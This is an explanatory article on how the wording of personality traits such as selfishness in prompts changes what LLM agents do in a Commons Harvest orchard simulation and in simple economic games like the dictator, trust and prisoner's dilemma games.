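# How the wording of a trait such as selfishness changes what LLM agents do

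## How is an LLM agent given a trait, and what counts as defining it?

Researchers who study groups of artificial agents often give each agent a character by describing it in words, for example "you are selfish". In a 2024 experiment, two groups of agents received the instruction to be selfish, and one group also received a definition of selfishness. The agents without the definition attacked each other often, while those with it attacked less and explored their surroundings more.

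Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) reported this difference in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* but had no explanation for it. To understand it, readers need some background on how such agents work and on the word "definition", which covers several quite different kinds of text.

### Agents, prompts and the loop between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. It describes the current situation in a prompt, gets an action back from the model, carries the action out, and starts again. Agents in these studies often run on the same model, so the differences between them have to come from the prompt. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) states that its agents share one model and that their individuality comes only from a profile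 the program inserts at run time.

The loop that Mosquera and colleagues built has more stages than most:

1. Observe. The program turns what the agent can see on the map into sentences ("Observed an apple at position [9, 20]") and passes on the ten nearest observations. The model decides whether the current plan still fits them.
2. Recall. After every thirty observations the model writes three questions about recent events, the program retrieves stored memories that bear on them, and the model turns these into three "insights" for later use.
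3. Plan. If the old plan no longer fits, the model writes a new one, with new goals.
4. Act. The model lists opportunities, threats and options, considers the consequences, and picks one action from a list of permitted ones.

The prompt at each of these stages includes the description of the agent's personality. One extra sentence about selfishness can therefore affect a move through the plan, the lessons the agent draws from its past, and the final choice.

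In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) use a simpler loop with one prompt per decision. The prompt contains a personality statement, the time, the remaining and finished tasks, and an instruction to choose the next task. They put the personality first to stress its importance.

A multi-agent simulation runs several such loops in one shared world, where each agent's actions change what the others find. In *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, agents on a grid look for food, send messages, and can give energy to neighbours or take it from them.

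The trait is never the only part of the prompt that influences what an agent does. In their planning prompt, Mosquera and colleagues ask every agent, including the cooperative ones, for behaviour that will "maximize its wellbeing". By contrast, the default prompt in *TerraLingua* gives agents "no set goal" and mentions exploring, cooperating and fighting as things they might like to do. The word "selfish" could easily have different effects in these two prompts.

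### Why apples make a dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. In the apple world of Mosquera and colleagues, for example, an agent earns a point for each apple it takes, and apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby. An agent that strips a tree therefore earns more points now but leaves fewer apples for everyone later.

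*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which agents harvest a shared resource. The resource could be anything that regrows, and here it is apples. Four agents share a stock of 16, the most the orchard can hold. In each round, an agent either holds back and takes an eighth of the stock, or grabs and takes a quarter. If S apples remain after the harvest, the stock regrows to S + 2S(1 − S/16), up to the limit of 16.

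- If all four hold back, each gets 2 apples, 8 remain, and the stock regrows to 16.
- If one agent grabs, it gets 4 apples instead of 2. Six remain, and the stock regrows only to 13.5, so everyone's next portion is smaller.
- If all four grab, each gets 4 apples, nothing remains, and nothing ever regrows.

"Selfish" is ambiguous in this game, which lasts twenty rounds. An agent that wants the most apples this round should grab as many as it can. An agent that wants the most apples over the whole game has good reason to hold back for much of it, at least if the others might do the same. Both are selfish in an ordinary sense, and an observer could easily mistake the second for a cooperator.

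### Seven ways to write selfishness into a prompt

Researchers have resolved this ambiguity to very different degrees. The table gives a short example of each form that a trait can take.

| Form | Example for selfishness | What the model still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trait label | "You are selfish." | What selfishness is, how strong it is, whether it includes harming others, and what it means in this world |
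| Adjectives with intensity words | "You are extremely selfish, very stingy and a bit unsympathetic." | How the adjectives combine, and which acts follow from them |
| Dispositional definition | "You care only about your own reward." | Which acts serve that motive |
| Behavioural definition | "You take every apple you can reach." | The motive, and what to do when no apple is within reach |
| Stated objective | "Maximise your wealth." | The means, the time span, and whether harm to others is acceptable |
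| Numerical trait score | "Selfishness: 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1." | What the number amounts to in conduct, and how 0.9 differs from 0.6 |
| Ready-made plan | "Turn 1: take 25 units. Turn 2: take 25 units." | Almost nothing, until events upset the plan |

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses little more than the trait label. The model is "a selfish decision maker" who has to divide $100 with another player and answer with a single whole number. Willis and colleagues also use bare labels, deliberately. They expect real users to give an AI assistant a general direction and leave the interpretation to the model, so that interpretation is part of what they want to measure. Bare labels seem right for their question but are much less suitable for finding out what selfish agents do in general, because "selfish" can mean anything from mild self-preference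 to ruthlessness, and the experimenter doesn't know which meaning the model used.

Listing other adjectives alongside a trait word narrows what it can mean. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fire in an office building and describes its agents with adjectives for the "big five" personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The paper's sample prompt contains 52 adjectives. "Selfish" is one of eleven for low agreeableness, along with "immoral", "dishonest" and "unkind", whose harsh tone may have a separate effect. The same agent is also "patient", "happy" and "orderly", and the model has to combine all of these into one personality. The prompt doesn't say how strong each trait is. Adding "very" or "a bit" would do that, but it still wouldn't specify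 how the agent should act.

Newsham and Prince separate the label from the adjectives, which helps show what each contributes. The label is "Imagine you are an extraverted person", the adjectives are in the phrase "characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public", and the agents receive the two joined into one sentence. The second half mostly replaces one trait word with three others, since it mentions neither a motive nor an act, though it could be called a definition of the first.

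A dispositional definition names a motive. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates how morality might evolve. Its prompt for one type of selfish agent emphasises personal survival and reproductive success, and doesn't require aggression towards other selfish agents. The model has to work out whether attacking, avoiding or befriending a rival works best.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, go to the other extreme. The prompt for their greedy agent in a shared fishery combines three forms from the table. It contains behavioural guidelines ("Always choose the highest resource amounts possible"), an objective (to use as many resource units as possible over the game, with a target of 200), and a schedule that gives the amount to take and a message to send to the others on each turn. A separate model writes this schedule before the game starts and revises the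 remaining turns during play. This design suits a study of how a group copes with a greedy member, but it reveals very little about what the acting model understands by greed, because the planning model has already worked out how to act greedily.

Stated objectives should be treated with some caution because they look like the purest form of selfishness but don't mention it. In the orchard game above, "maximise your wealth" is compatible with holding back in most rounds. "You care only about your own reward" adds that other agents' losses don't matter, but it doesn't specify a time span either. An agent given either instruction might spare the trees out of self-interest.

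Trait scores have a different problem, which is that the scale may not measure the trait in question. Agents in *TerraLingua* have eight scores, most of them between −1 and 1, but none is for selfishness. The nearest candidates are low agreeableness, described in the accompanying table as "critical, aggressive", and low honesty, described as "calculating, status-seeking", which are rather different personalities. The prompt in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* gives scores from 0 to 1 for cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness, along with the group's average for each, so the model at least has something to compare the scores with.

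Many prompts mix the forms. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) has a "Selfish" persona for a buying and selling game, and it specifies each persona with a definition, goals and key characteristics. Three different prompts convey the persona, so that the persona doesn't depend on any single directive. This probably brings out the character more reliably, but nobody can tell afterwards which words produced the behaviour.

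### Rewording that keeps the meaning, and rewording that changes it

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which behaviour changes when someone rewords the prompt. High sensitivity isn't always a fault. Replacing "selfish" with "generous" should change an agent's behaviour, because the instruction has changed. But "egoistic" means about the same as "selfish", so a large change in behaviour after swapping those words is unwanted noise, and it shows that the result depends on the word rather than the trait. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses both words, "selfish" in one version of the $100 prompt and "egoistic" in another.

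Willis and colleagues guard against such noise by using four words for each attitude. The selfish words are "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish", and the collective words are "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial". Each of their three models wrote 128 strategies per word for each game.

They then checked whether the words behaved as synonyms. They recorded how every strategy responds to every possible course of play by its opponents in a short game, and averaged these responses for each word. For each word they computed *d*_own, the distance from its strategies to those for the other three words in its set, and *d*_other, the distance to those for the opposite set. A ratio *d*_own/*d*_other below 1 means that the word's strategies are closer to those for its own set. All four selfish words had ratios below 1 in all three games. In the game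 with the regrowing resource, the strategies for "collective" were closer to the selfish ones for all three models.

That failure has at least two possible explanations. The models may be responding erratically to a word that means the same as "altruistic", or "collective" may mean something different and the models are responding to that difference. The distances can't distinguish between these explanations because they only measure behaviour. To call a change in behaviour noise, researchers first need separate evidence that the meaning stayed the same, such as the judgments of human readers.

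Adding a definition to a trait label can restate the label or give the agent a new instruction. If a prompt already contains "You are selfish", adding "which means that you put your own interests before those of others" gives an English speaker no new information, so any change in the agent's conduct looks like noise. Adding "which means that you take the last apple from a tree whenever you can" is a new instruction, and if more trees die, it is because the agent followed it.

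Even a dictionary-style definition can change what a trait means to the model. If the model took the bare word "selfish" to include hostility, adding a sentence that mentions only self-interest removes that part of the meaning, even though a human reader would see a harmless clarification. Whether a definition preserves a label's meaning therefore depends partly on how the model read the label in the first place, which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

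Mosquera and colleagues added a definition that they describe as giving the "expected behavior of someone selfish for the given scenario". Because this behavioural definition adds content to the label, some change in the agents' conduct was to be expected. But their article doesn't print the definition's wording, so a reader can't check whether the agents that explored more and attacked less were following it.

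## What happened when selfish agents were also told what selfishness means?

Mosquera and colleagues ran the same orchard game with three LLM agents under five descriptions of the agents' character. Two of the descriptions tell the agents to be selfish and differ only in that one also defines selfishness. *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* published the article in February 2026, but a version from June 2024 already contains the results, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

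### The orchard

The game, Commons Harvest, belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of test worlds DeepMind built to study how artificial agents treat each other. In this version, the agents move around an 18-row, 24-column grid with six apple trees. Each tree is a patch of connected tiles, and each tile holds either an apple or the grass where an apple used to be. An agent takes an apple by moving onto its tile and earns a reward of 1.

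At every step, a grass tile has some chance of growing a new apple. The chance depends on how many of the twelve tiles within a straight-line distance of two tiles hold apples. If none do, the grass disappears, and it comes back only if an apple later grows within two tiles of it. A tree can therefore recover slowly from a single apple, but once it has none, it stays bare for the rest of the game.

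Agents can also attack by firing a beam. An agent hit by the beam leaves the game for five steps, then reappears at a random point in the starting area. Attacking is the only way for one agent to act directly on another, and agents can't talk to each other.

An attack in this game isn't necessarily hostile or selfish. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes test scenarios in which most players share the orchard with a few greedy bots. Its solution is to harvest sustainably and zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch. Mosquera and colleagues also say the group does best if agents spare the last apple on each tree and attack anyone who harvests unsustainably. A count of attacks doesn't show whether an agent drove a rival away from a tree to strip it or to keep the rival from stripping it.

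The orchard was also fairly uncrowded, with three agents and six trees, so an agent that met a rival could often find apples elsewhere. By comparison, the standard game has seven players and six patches, according to *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses it to compare learning methods.

### Three agents and five descriptions

GPT-4 chose the agents' actions and GPT-3.5 ran most of the other modules, such as those for planning and reflecting on past events, so two different models interpreted the personality text.

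On its turn, an agent picks one of four kinds of high-level action:

- go to a position on the map
- explore towards a position
- stay put
- immobilise a named player at a given position, which is the attack

The program then works out the individual moves. An agent can't explore and attack on the same turn, so more exploration leaves fewer turns for everything else.

The agents knew the rule for regrowth, but nobody told them the best strategy. Their description of the world explained apples, grass, trees and walls but didn't mention attacks. They learned about attacks from their list of permitted actions and from messages about nearby events, such as a report that someone was attacked. The model had to guess what immobilising another player was good for, and the personality text was one of the few things it could base the guess on.

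Agents did, however, get some encouragement to explore in every condition. The prompt for choosing an action includes how much of the map the agent has explored and a reminder that walking towards the edge of its view will bring new observations.

All three agents in a game had the same description, and the authors ran ten games with each of the five descriptions. A game ended when the apples ran out or it reached a limit, typically 100 rounds. The main measure was the average reward per agent. The table describes the conditions and results in words because the authors plot the rewards and attack counts without listing the numbers.

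| Condition | Text about personality | Reward per agent | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personality | None | Highest | Many |
| Selfish | An instruction to be selfish | Middle | Many |
| Selfish with definition | The same, plus the behaviour expected of someone selfish in this game | Middle | Clearly fewer than with the instruction alone |
| Cooperative | An instruction to be cooperative | Lowest | Few |
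| Cooperative with definition | The same, plus a short account of how to cooperate in this game | Lowest | Few |

### Fewer attacks, more exploring

Mosquera and colleagues call the gap in attacks between the two selfish groups "strange" and "intriguing". The agents given a definition of selfishness explored instead, and the researchers write that the reason "remains a mistery".

Agents with no personality also attacked often, and the authors remark that the agents simply told to be selfish behaved much like them. The bare instruction to be selfish may therefore have added little aggression to what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did anyway. Adding a definition of selfishness seems to have brought attacks below this default level, though not as low as in the cooperative groups. An explanation of the result needs to cover why agents given the definition attacked less than agents with no personality, as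 well as why they attacked less than agents simply told to be selfish.

The authors suggest that the models partly ignore the personality they are given. That could explain why the selfish agents behaved similarly to the agents with no personality, but it can't explain why the definition had an effect, since the models evidently did not ignore it.

The evidence that defining selfishness reduced attacks is stronger than the evidence that it increased exploration. The paper plots how often agents decided to attack and how often the beam hit someone. For exploration, it only states that agents given the definition chose it more frequently, with no chart or count. Readers can't tell how large the increase was or whether it roughly matched the drop in attacks. Ten games per condition may also be too few to rule out chance.

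### Cooperation as not attacking

Agents instructed to cooperate earned the lowest rewards, which surprised the authors. They attribute the ranking mainly to the number of attacks. In their view, the models equated cooperation with not attacking, "even when attacking may be the only viable strategy" against an uncooperative agent.

This is a plausible account of how a language model would read the word. People don't normally call shooting a colleague cooperation, and the model would have to think through the rules of this orchard to see why it might be. The short explanation of how to cooperate in the game didn't help, since the agents that received it also rarely attacked.

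It's less clear that the lack of attacks caused the low rewards. The main five conditions contained no greedy bots, and every agent in the cooperative games had instructions to cooperate, so there was no designated cheat to restrain. Attacks could still have helped by keeping agents away from the trees for a few steps while apples regrew. But the evidence that attacks affected rewards comes from comparing groups that may have differed in other ways too. Running the same five conditions without the attack action would test this directly. If attacks caused the differences in reward, the ranking should largely disappear.

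The defined selfish agents attacked less than the other selfish agents, so if the authors' explanation is right, they should also have earned less. The article's text doesn't compare the two groups' earnings, and says only that the selfish groups earned amounts between those of the other groups.

Mosquera and colleagues also measured the proportion of times agents moved closer to the nearest apple when it was the last one on its tree. This proportion was similar in all five conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because the agent sometimes couldn't see the apple. Moving closer to an apple also isn't the same as eating it.

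Even so, it's odd that neither the trait labels nor the definitions seem to have much affected whether agents took a tree's last apple, since that choice most directly separates restraint from greed in this game. The authors interpret the behaviour in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When discussing the rewards, they suggest that the selfish agents tended to harvest sustainably despite their instructions. When discussing the last apples, they conclude that agents in general had a limited understanding of the consequences of their actions. The second interpretation seems safer, because an agent that doesn't realise a tree is about to die will treat the last apple the same way whatever its character.

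### Harder orchards

In one set of harder games, three agents shared a single tree in a confined space. They were told to be cooperative, told to be selfish, or given no personality. The cooperative agents collected apples a little more slowly and kept the tree alive slightly longer, but their reward wasn't considerably better. The trait label therefore had some effect on harvesting when the agents were all watching the same tree. None of these groups received a definition, so the comparison between a label and a definition comes only from the six-tree orchard.

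In another set of games, two LLM agents played against two bots that had learned through reinforcement learning to harvest without restraint and attack others. The bots collected more apples and attacked almost five times as often, but they frequently attacked at nothing when they had no apples in view, and the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. In half of the games, at least one agent did better than a bot. In those games, the agents found trees more easily than the bots did and tended to attack anyone taking apples from the same tree. This suggests that an agent can both explore and attack effectively over a whole game, even though it can't do both in one turn.

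### Pedro

A further experiment tested what agents do when they know that another agent is selfish. One of three agents, Pedro, was told to be selfish and given the definition. The other two had no personality. All three knew from the start that one of them was acting entirely selfishly and that his unsustainable consumption put the orchard at risk.

The two agents without a personality aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. Each had only two possible targets, so random attacks would have hit Pedro about half the time. Mosquera and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents used the information to protect the orchard. They conclude that agents need a way to get such information, by observing others or by communicating.

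The agents clearly responded to the information, but it isn't clear that they responded to anything Pedro did. The warning named him and described him as a risk before anyone had taken an apple. Testing whether his conduct mattered would have required a game in which the agents received the same warning but Pedro behaved like everyone else. If he still drew most of the attacks, the warning alone would be enough to explain them.

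Agents with no selfish instructions readily attacked the agent they had been warned about. This makes it harder to treat a high number of attacks elsewhere in the study as a sign of selfishness.

### The missing definitions

The appendices reproduce the description of the world and the prompts for the various modules. Each prompt has numbered slots for things like the agent's name, current plan and personality. The appendices omit the text that went into the personality slot for both cooperation and selfishness. In the passage on Pedro, the authors refer to the "previously described definition of selfishness", but the article never gives its wording.

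Selfish agents that were also given a definition of selfishness didn't approach last apples more often than the other groups did. This is a weak clue that either the definition didn't include an instruction to strip every tree bare, or the agents didn't follow it.

Even the prompts printed in the article may differ slightly from what the models received. The prompt for choosing an action contains the name "Laura" where one would expect a slot for the agent's name. One sample memory includes an action called "grab apple", which isn't among the four kinds listed in the article. These are probably slips or simplifications, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to work from the project's code, in the CooperativeGPT repository, rather than from the article.

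The article's second author, Pinzón Roncancio (2023), studied LLM agents of the same general design in the same game for his undergraduate thesis at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, *Aprendizaje por refuerzo multiagente en entornos sociales*. He reports that their behaviour was highly sensitive to how the prompts were constructed and to the information about the agents that they contained. This is consistent with a sentence or two of definition having a large effect, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the two studies share an author, a university, a game and a kind of agent.

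### Did the games with definitions last longer?

According to the last appendix, games with the bare selfish instruction took 128 minutes on average, and games that added the definition took well over 200. For the cooperative instruction, the average was 120 minutes without the definition and 213 with it. Games where the agents were given no personality averaged 151 minutes.

Differences this large could affect how to read the attack counts, which are totals per game rather than rates. The low total for the selfish agents given a definition would be even more striking if they had played many more rounds, because they would have had more chances to attack. If they had played fewer, a shorter game would explain part of the difference.

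But the table doesn't give the number of rounds, and running time is a poor guide to it. Running time includes any repeated requests and the wait for OpenAI's servers, which can vary a lot from one day to the next. It also depends on how often agents stop to make new plans.

Most of the extra time in the selfish pair probably wasn't spent on extra play. Each additional round requires more paid calls to the models, but the average cost rose only about 13%, from $8.60 to $9.73, while the running time rose by more than half. If the number of rounds had grown in proportion to the running time, the cost should have been above $13.

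The games with a single tree support the same point. With the bare selfish instruction, they cost $0.83 and took 14 minutes, roughly a tenth of the cost and time of the six-tree games. They were presumably short because a game stops when the apples run out. Cost and time should change together when the amount of play changes, as they did here, but adding the definition of selfishness didn't raise both together.

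The number of rounds may still have increased modestly. The 13% could also come from more frequent planning or from longer prompts, since a definition adds text to every call.

The cooperative pair is harder to interpret because both figures rose sharply, and the average cost went from $7.00 to $15.63. The authors used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for the games that included the definition of cooperation, so the prompt and the provider changed at the same time. An attack rate per round would avoid all of these problems, and the game logs should contain the data to calculate it.

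### Newer models in the same orchard

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the five conditions with newer models, so the effect of the definition has been shown only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023 and 2024. However, researchers have tested newer models in related versions of Commons Harvest.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in an orchard where apples come in different colours and stages of ripeness. Agents were not told how much each kind was worth or how fast it regrew, and had to discover this over five trials on the same map. Each team was made up of five copies of one model. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most, and only it and GPT-6 Sol did clearly better than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Every team eventually used up the apples.

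The strongest model that Guo and colleagues tested wrote notes that included explicit reasoning about the dilemma, but its teams still used up the apples. Understanding the problem evidently isn't enough to solve it, which bears on the suggestion that the older agents overharvested because they didn't understand the consequences. Guo and colleagues compared models under a fixed prompt that explains the rules, so their results can't show whether a definition of selfishness would still change what the models do.

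Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, took most of their list of actions from Mosquera and colleagues, but they trained small models to play instead of describing a character to them. They warn against comparing numbers directly with the earlier work, because the studies differ in the number of agents, the length of the games and the measures. In Commons Harvest, training made the agents much better at keeping patches of apples alive but hardly changed their rewards. This is still relevant to the older experiment because it shows that agents with similar rewards can behave quite differently, which is a good reason to record attacks, exploration and harvesting separately, as the 2024 study tried to do.

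Other researchers have repeated experiments with GovSim, a similar simulation in which LLM agents share a limited resource. *Reproducibility Study* reran it with small open models such as Phi-4, and *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reproduced the original results to a large degree, then tested more recent models. The orchard experiment would be cheap to repeat. Based on the average costs in the appendix, the twenty games of the selfish pair cost about $183, and all fifty games in the five conditions cost about $495.

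## How do agents told to be selfish play simple economic games?

In the orchard, an agent had a map, a memory, a plan and four kinds of action, so it was rarely obvious what a perfectly selfish agent would do next. Economists use much smaller games, in which a player makes only one or two kinds of choice and anyone can calculate the selfish one. These games make it easier to see whether an agent told to be selfish acts selfishly.

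| Game | How it works | Purely selfish move |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another. The other player has no say. | Give nothing. |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | In each of several rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. | Defect in the last round. Before that, it depends on how the other player reacts. |
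| Trust game | A sender passes some points to a receiver, and the points triple on the way. The receiver then decides how many to send back. | The receiver returns nothing. A sender who expects this sends nothing. |
| Ultimatum game | A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. | The responder accepts any amount above zero. A proposer who expects this offers the smallest possible amount. |

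"Purely selfish" here means caring only about one's own payoff. Most people don't play like this. Human dictators, for example, usually give something away.

### The strategist, the politician and the trader

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in the dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The models are several generations old, but the article is a good place to start because it prints every description they received.

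The agents were in five groups, each with three descriptions. The table shows one description per group and the average results for the whole group.

| Group | Example: "You are..." | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others" | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork" | 62% | 38% |
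| Control | "a participant in a psychology experiment" | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success above all else" | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain" | 34% | 3% |

None of the three selfish descriptions contains the word "selfish". The other two are a "shrewd businessperson" who exploits opportunities for profit and a "calculating politician" who seeks power "by any means necessary". All three are close to dispositional definitions, but they also give the agent an occupation and make it sound rather sly. The selfish and competitive groups are also hard to separate. The ruthless trader counts as competitive, although he puts personal gain first, much like the strategist.

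Phelps and Russell paired each description with 30 random combinations of incidental features, such as capital letters, the order of the options, and whether the options were named with colours or numbers. Formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps between groups.

In the dictator game, the selfish agents acted almost exactly as their descriptions suggested. Each could give away up to $4 in whole dollars, and they gave about 20 cents on average.

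Always defecting isn't necessarily the selfish way to play the prisoner's dilemma, so the selfish agents' 41% cooperation rate may not be the failure it looks like by comparison. The researchers rejected their formal hypothesis that selfish agents would cooperate as little as possible with every partner. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other got nothing. The partners were four simple scripts. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat, which means copying the agent's previous move. One of these two opened with cooperation and the other with defection.

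Against the tit-for-tat script that opens with cooperation, an agent that always defects earns $22 ($7 once and $3 five times), while an agent that cooperates for five rounds and defects in the sixth earns $32. The second plan is also best against the other tit-for-tat script, where it earns $27 and constant defection earns $18. Constant defection is best against the two remaining scripts. An agent that cared only about money and knew its partner's script in advance would therefore cooperate in about 42% of all rounds, almost the same as the selfish agents' 41%.

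The match is a coincidence, because the agents didn't cooperate with the right partners. With the two older versions of GPT-3.5, selfish agents cooperated more with the script that always cooperated than with the one that always defected, even though defecting against the former would have earned them $7 in every round. With the newest version, the partner made no statistically significant difference, so the agents evidently weren't working out the best response. Still, one can infer little about selfishness from an average cooperation rate in a repeated game without knowing who the partners were. Phelps and Russell had conjectured that selfish agents would sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust and then exploit it, which fits poorly with their hypothesis that such agents would cooperate minimally.

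Other groups strayed from their descriptions too:

- The competitive agents cooperated less than the selfish ones, when the researchers had expected slightly more.
- Altruistic agents running on the two older versions cooperated less with partners who defected, although a selfless philanthropist presumably wouldn't. With the newest version, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.
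- In the dictator game, the altruistic agents didn't give significantly more than the cooperative ones, and their typical gift was half the money.
- Cooperative agents treated a partner who always defected about as well as a tit-for-tat partner who had only opened with a defection.

Phelps and Russell also describe earlier work by Horton, who gave GPT-3 models a plain dispositional definition: "You only care about your own payoff." Agents with this instruction tended to refuse even a small sacrifice that would have helped the other player a lot. The instruction worked in the newer versions of GPT-3 but made no difference in the older ones, so a model can fail to follow a clear definition because it isn't capable enough.

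### A selfish sender that still sends

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, gave the models something closer to a bare trait label. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) to play the trust game as selfish players. Each player started with 12 points, and the sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points to the other player.

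When told to be selfish, ChatGPT-4 sent an average of 23% of its points in the one-shot game and 35% in the first round of a six-round game. As a receiver, it returned 7% of what it held in the one-shot game and 19% in the six-round game.

Whether sending points was a mistake depends on how much the receiver returns. A sender who passes on 4 points leaves the receiver with 24 and breaks even if the receiver returns a sixth of them. A sender who passes on all 12 leaves the receiver with 48 and needs a quarter back to break even. The model played both sides, so the selfish sender faced a selfish receiver. In the one-shot game, the receiver returned so little that sending anything lost points on average. In the repeated game, the 19% it returned was just about enough to cover the smallest transfer, and a sender also has some reason to build trust for later rounds. Sending 35% in the repeated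 game is therefore easier to reconcile with selfishness than sending 23% in the one-shot game.

Claude was less consistent. As a selfish receiver it returned nothing in either game, as the theory predicts. As a selfish sender it sent 20% of its points in the one-shot game and 66% in the repeated game, but only 18% in a variant that a die roll could end early. A sender gains only if the receiver returns points, and Claude returned none as a selfish receiver, so its transfers to another selfish agent look more like random variation than strategy. Bard sent around half of its points even when told to be selfish.

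The selfish ChatGPT-4 agents, though, acted more selfishly than selfish people did. Ou and colleagues compared them with people who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game. Those people still sent about half of their points in the one-shot trust game. This comparison group was small, about 30% of 82 participants, all of them women.

The data collection method also calls for some caution. The researchers typed their requests into the public chat pages, and each request for the one-shot game asked the model to play against itself 30 times. A model that writes out 30 games at once might vary the results to make them look realistic, instead of deciding each game on its merits. This would produce some sending even from a model that can work out the selfish answer. Asking for one decision at a time would show whether this happened.

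Despite these problems, the wording mattered. Changing the persona affected the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching models did.

The ultimatum game is harder to use for this purpose, because a responder who accepts a low offer could be selfish or merely easy-going. Phelps and Russell summarise an experiment by Guo in which ChatGPT-3.5 agents were told to value profit and strategy, and some were also told to have social preferences. The agents with social preferences accepted more often. But a purely selfish responder accepts every offer above zero, so a high acceptance rate doesn't reveal the agent's motive.

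### When "selfish" means more cooperation

A much larger and more recent experiment found that telling an agent to be selfish can make it cooperate more. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and its current version uses data the researchers assembled in August and September.

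The experiment mainly tested whether the size of the payoffs matters. In theory it shouldn't, because multiplying every payoff by ten is like counting in cents instead of dimes, and the best move stays the same. Each model played 2,000 games, covering five languages and ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. The multiplier mattered a lot for some models. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions when payoffs were multiplied by 0.01 and in 91% when they were doubled.

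The prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation and asks each agent to keep its total penalty as low as possible. It calls the two moves Option A and Option B. The standard penalties are:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 6 each | Agent 0, partner 10 |
| **Agent chooses B** | Agent 10, partner 0 | 2 each |

Option A gives the agent a lower penalty whatever the partner does, but both players do better if they both choose B than if they both choose A. Choosing A is therefore defection, and choosing B is cooperation.

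Each agent also received a one-line trait label, "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", and never learned its partner's label. The next table shows how many percentage points more often the cooperative agents chose B than the selfish agents did. A negative number means the selfish agents cooperated more. The first column covers the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, and the second covers the other eight. The last row shows a sixth model, which Han and colleagues report only in the appendix because its provider marks it as a preview.

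| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |

Qwen3 235B is the most extreme case. Across all scales, it cooperated in 7.2% of decisions when told to be cooperative and in 79.8% when told to be selfish. Grok 4.20 also cooperated more at every scale when told to be selfish. Based on its published averages, it cooperated in roughly 55% of decisions when told to be cooperative and 88% when told to be selfish. Only the sixth model followed both labels throughout.

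### Cooperative with whom?

Han and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for Qwen3 and Grok but make no claim about the cause. In the story, a cooperative suspect could be cooperating with either the partner in crime or the interrogators.

In the classic story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or inform on the other. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free. So in the table of penalties, A is informing and B is staying silent.

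An agent told to be cooperative might take this to mean cooperating with its partner. It then stays silent by choosing B, and the experiment records cooperation. But the agent might instead take it to mean cooperating with the police, since a "cooperative" suspect in a crime report is usually one who talks. It then chooses A, and the experiment records defection even though the agent followed its instruction. Two agents that both chose A would each get a penalty of 6 per round, or 60 over the game, compared with 20 each if both stayed silent.

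This explanation fits the 7.2% well but the 79.8% less well, because a selfish suspect would normally inform on a partner to go free. It fits the 79.8% only if the model treats "selfish" simply as the opposite of "cooperative", so that a selfish suspect is one who won't help the police.

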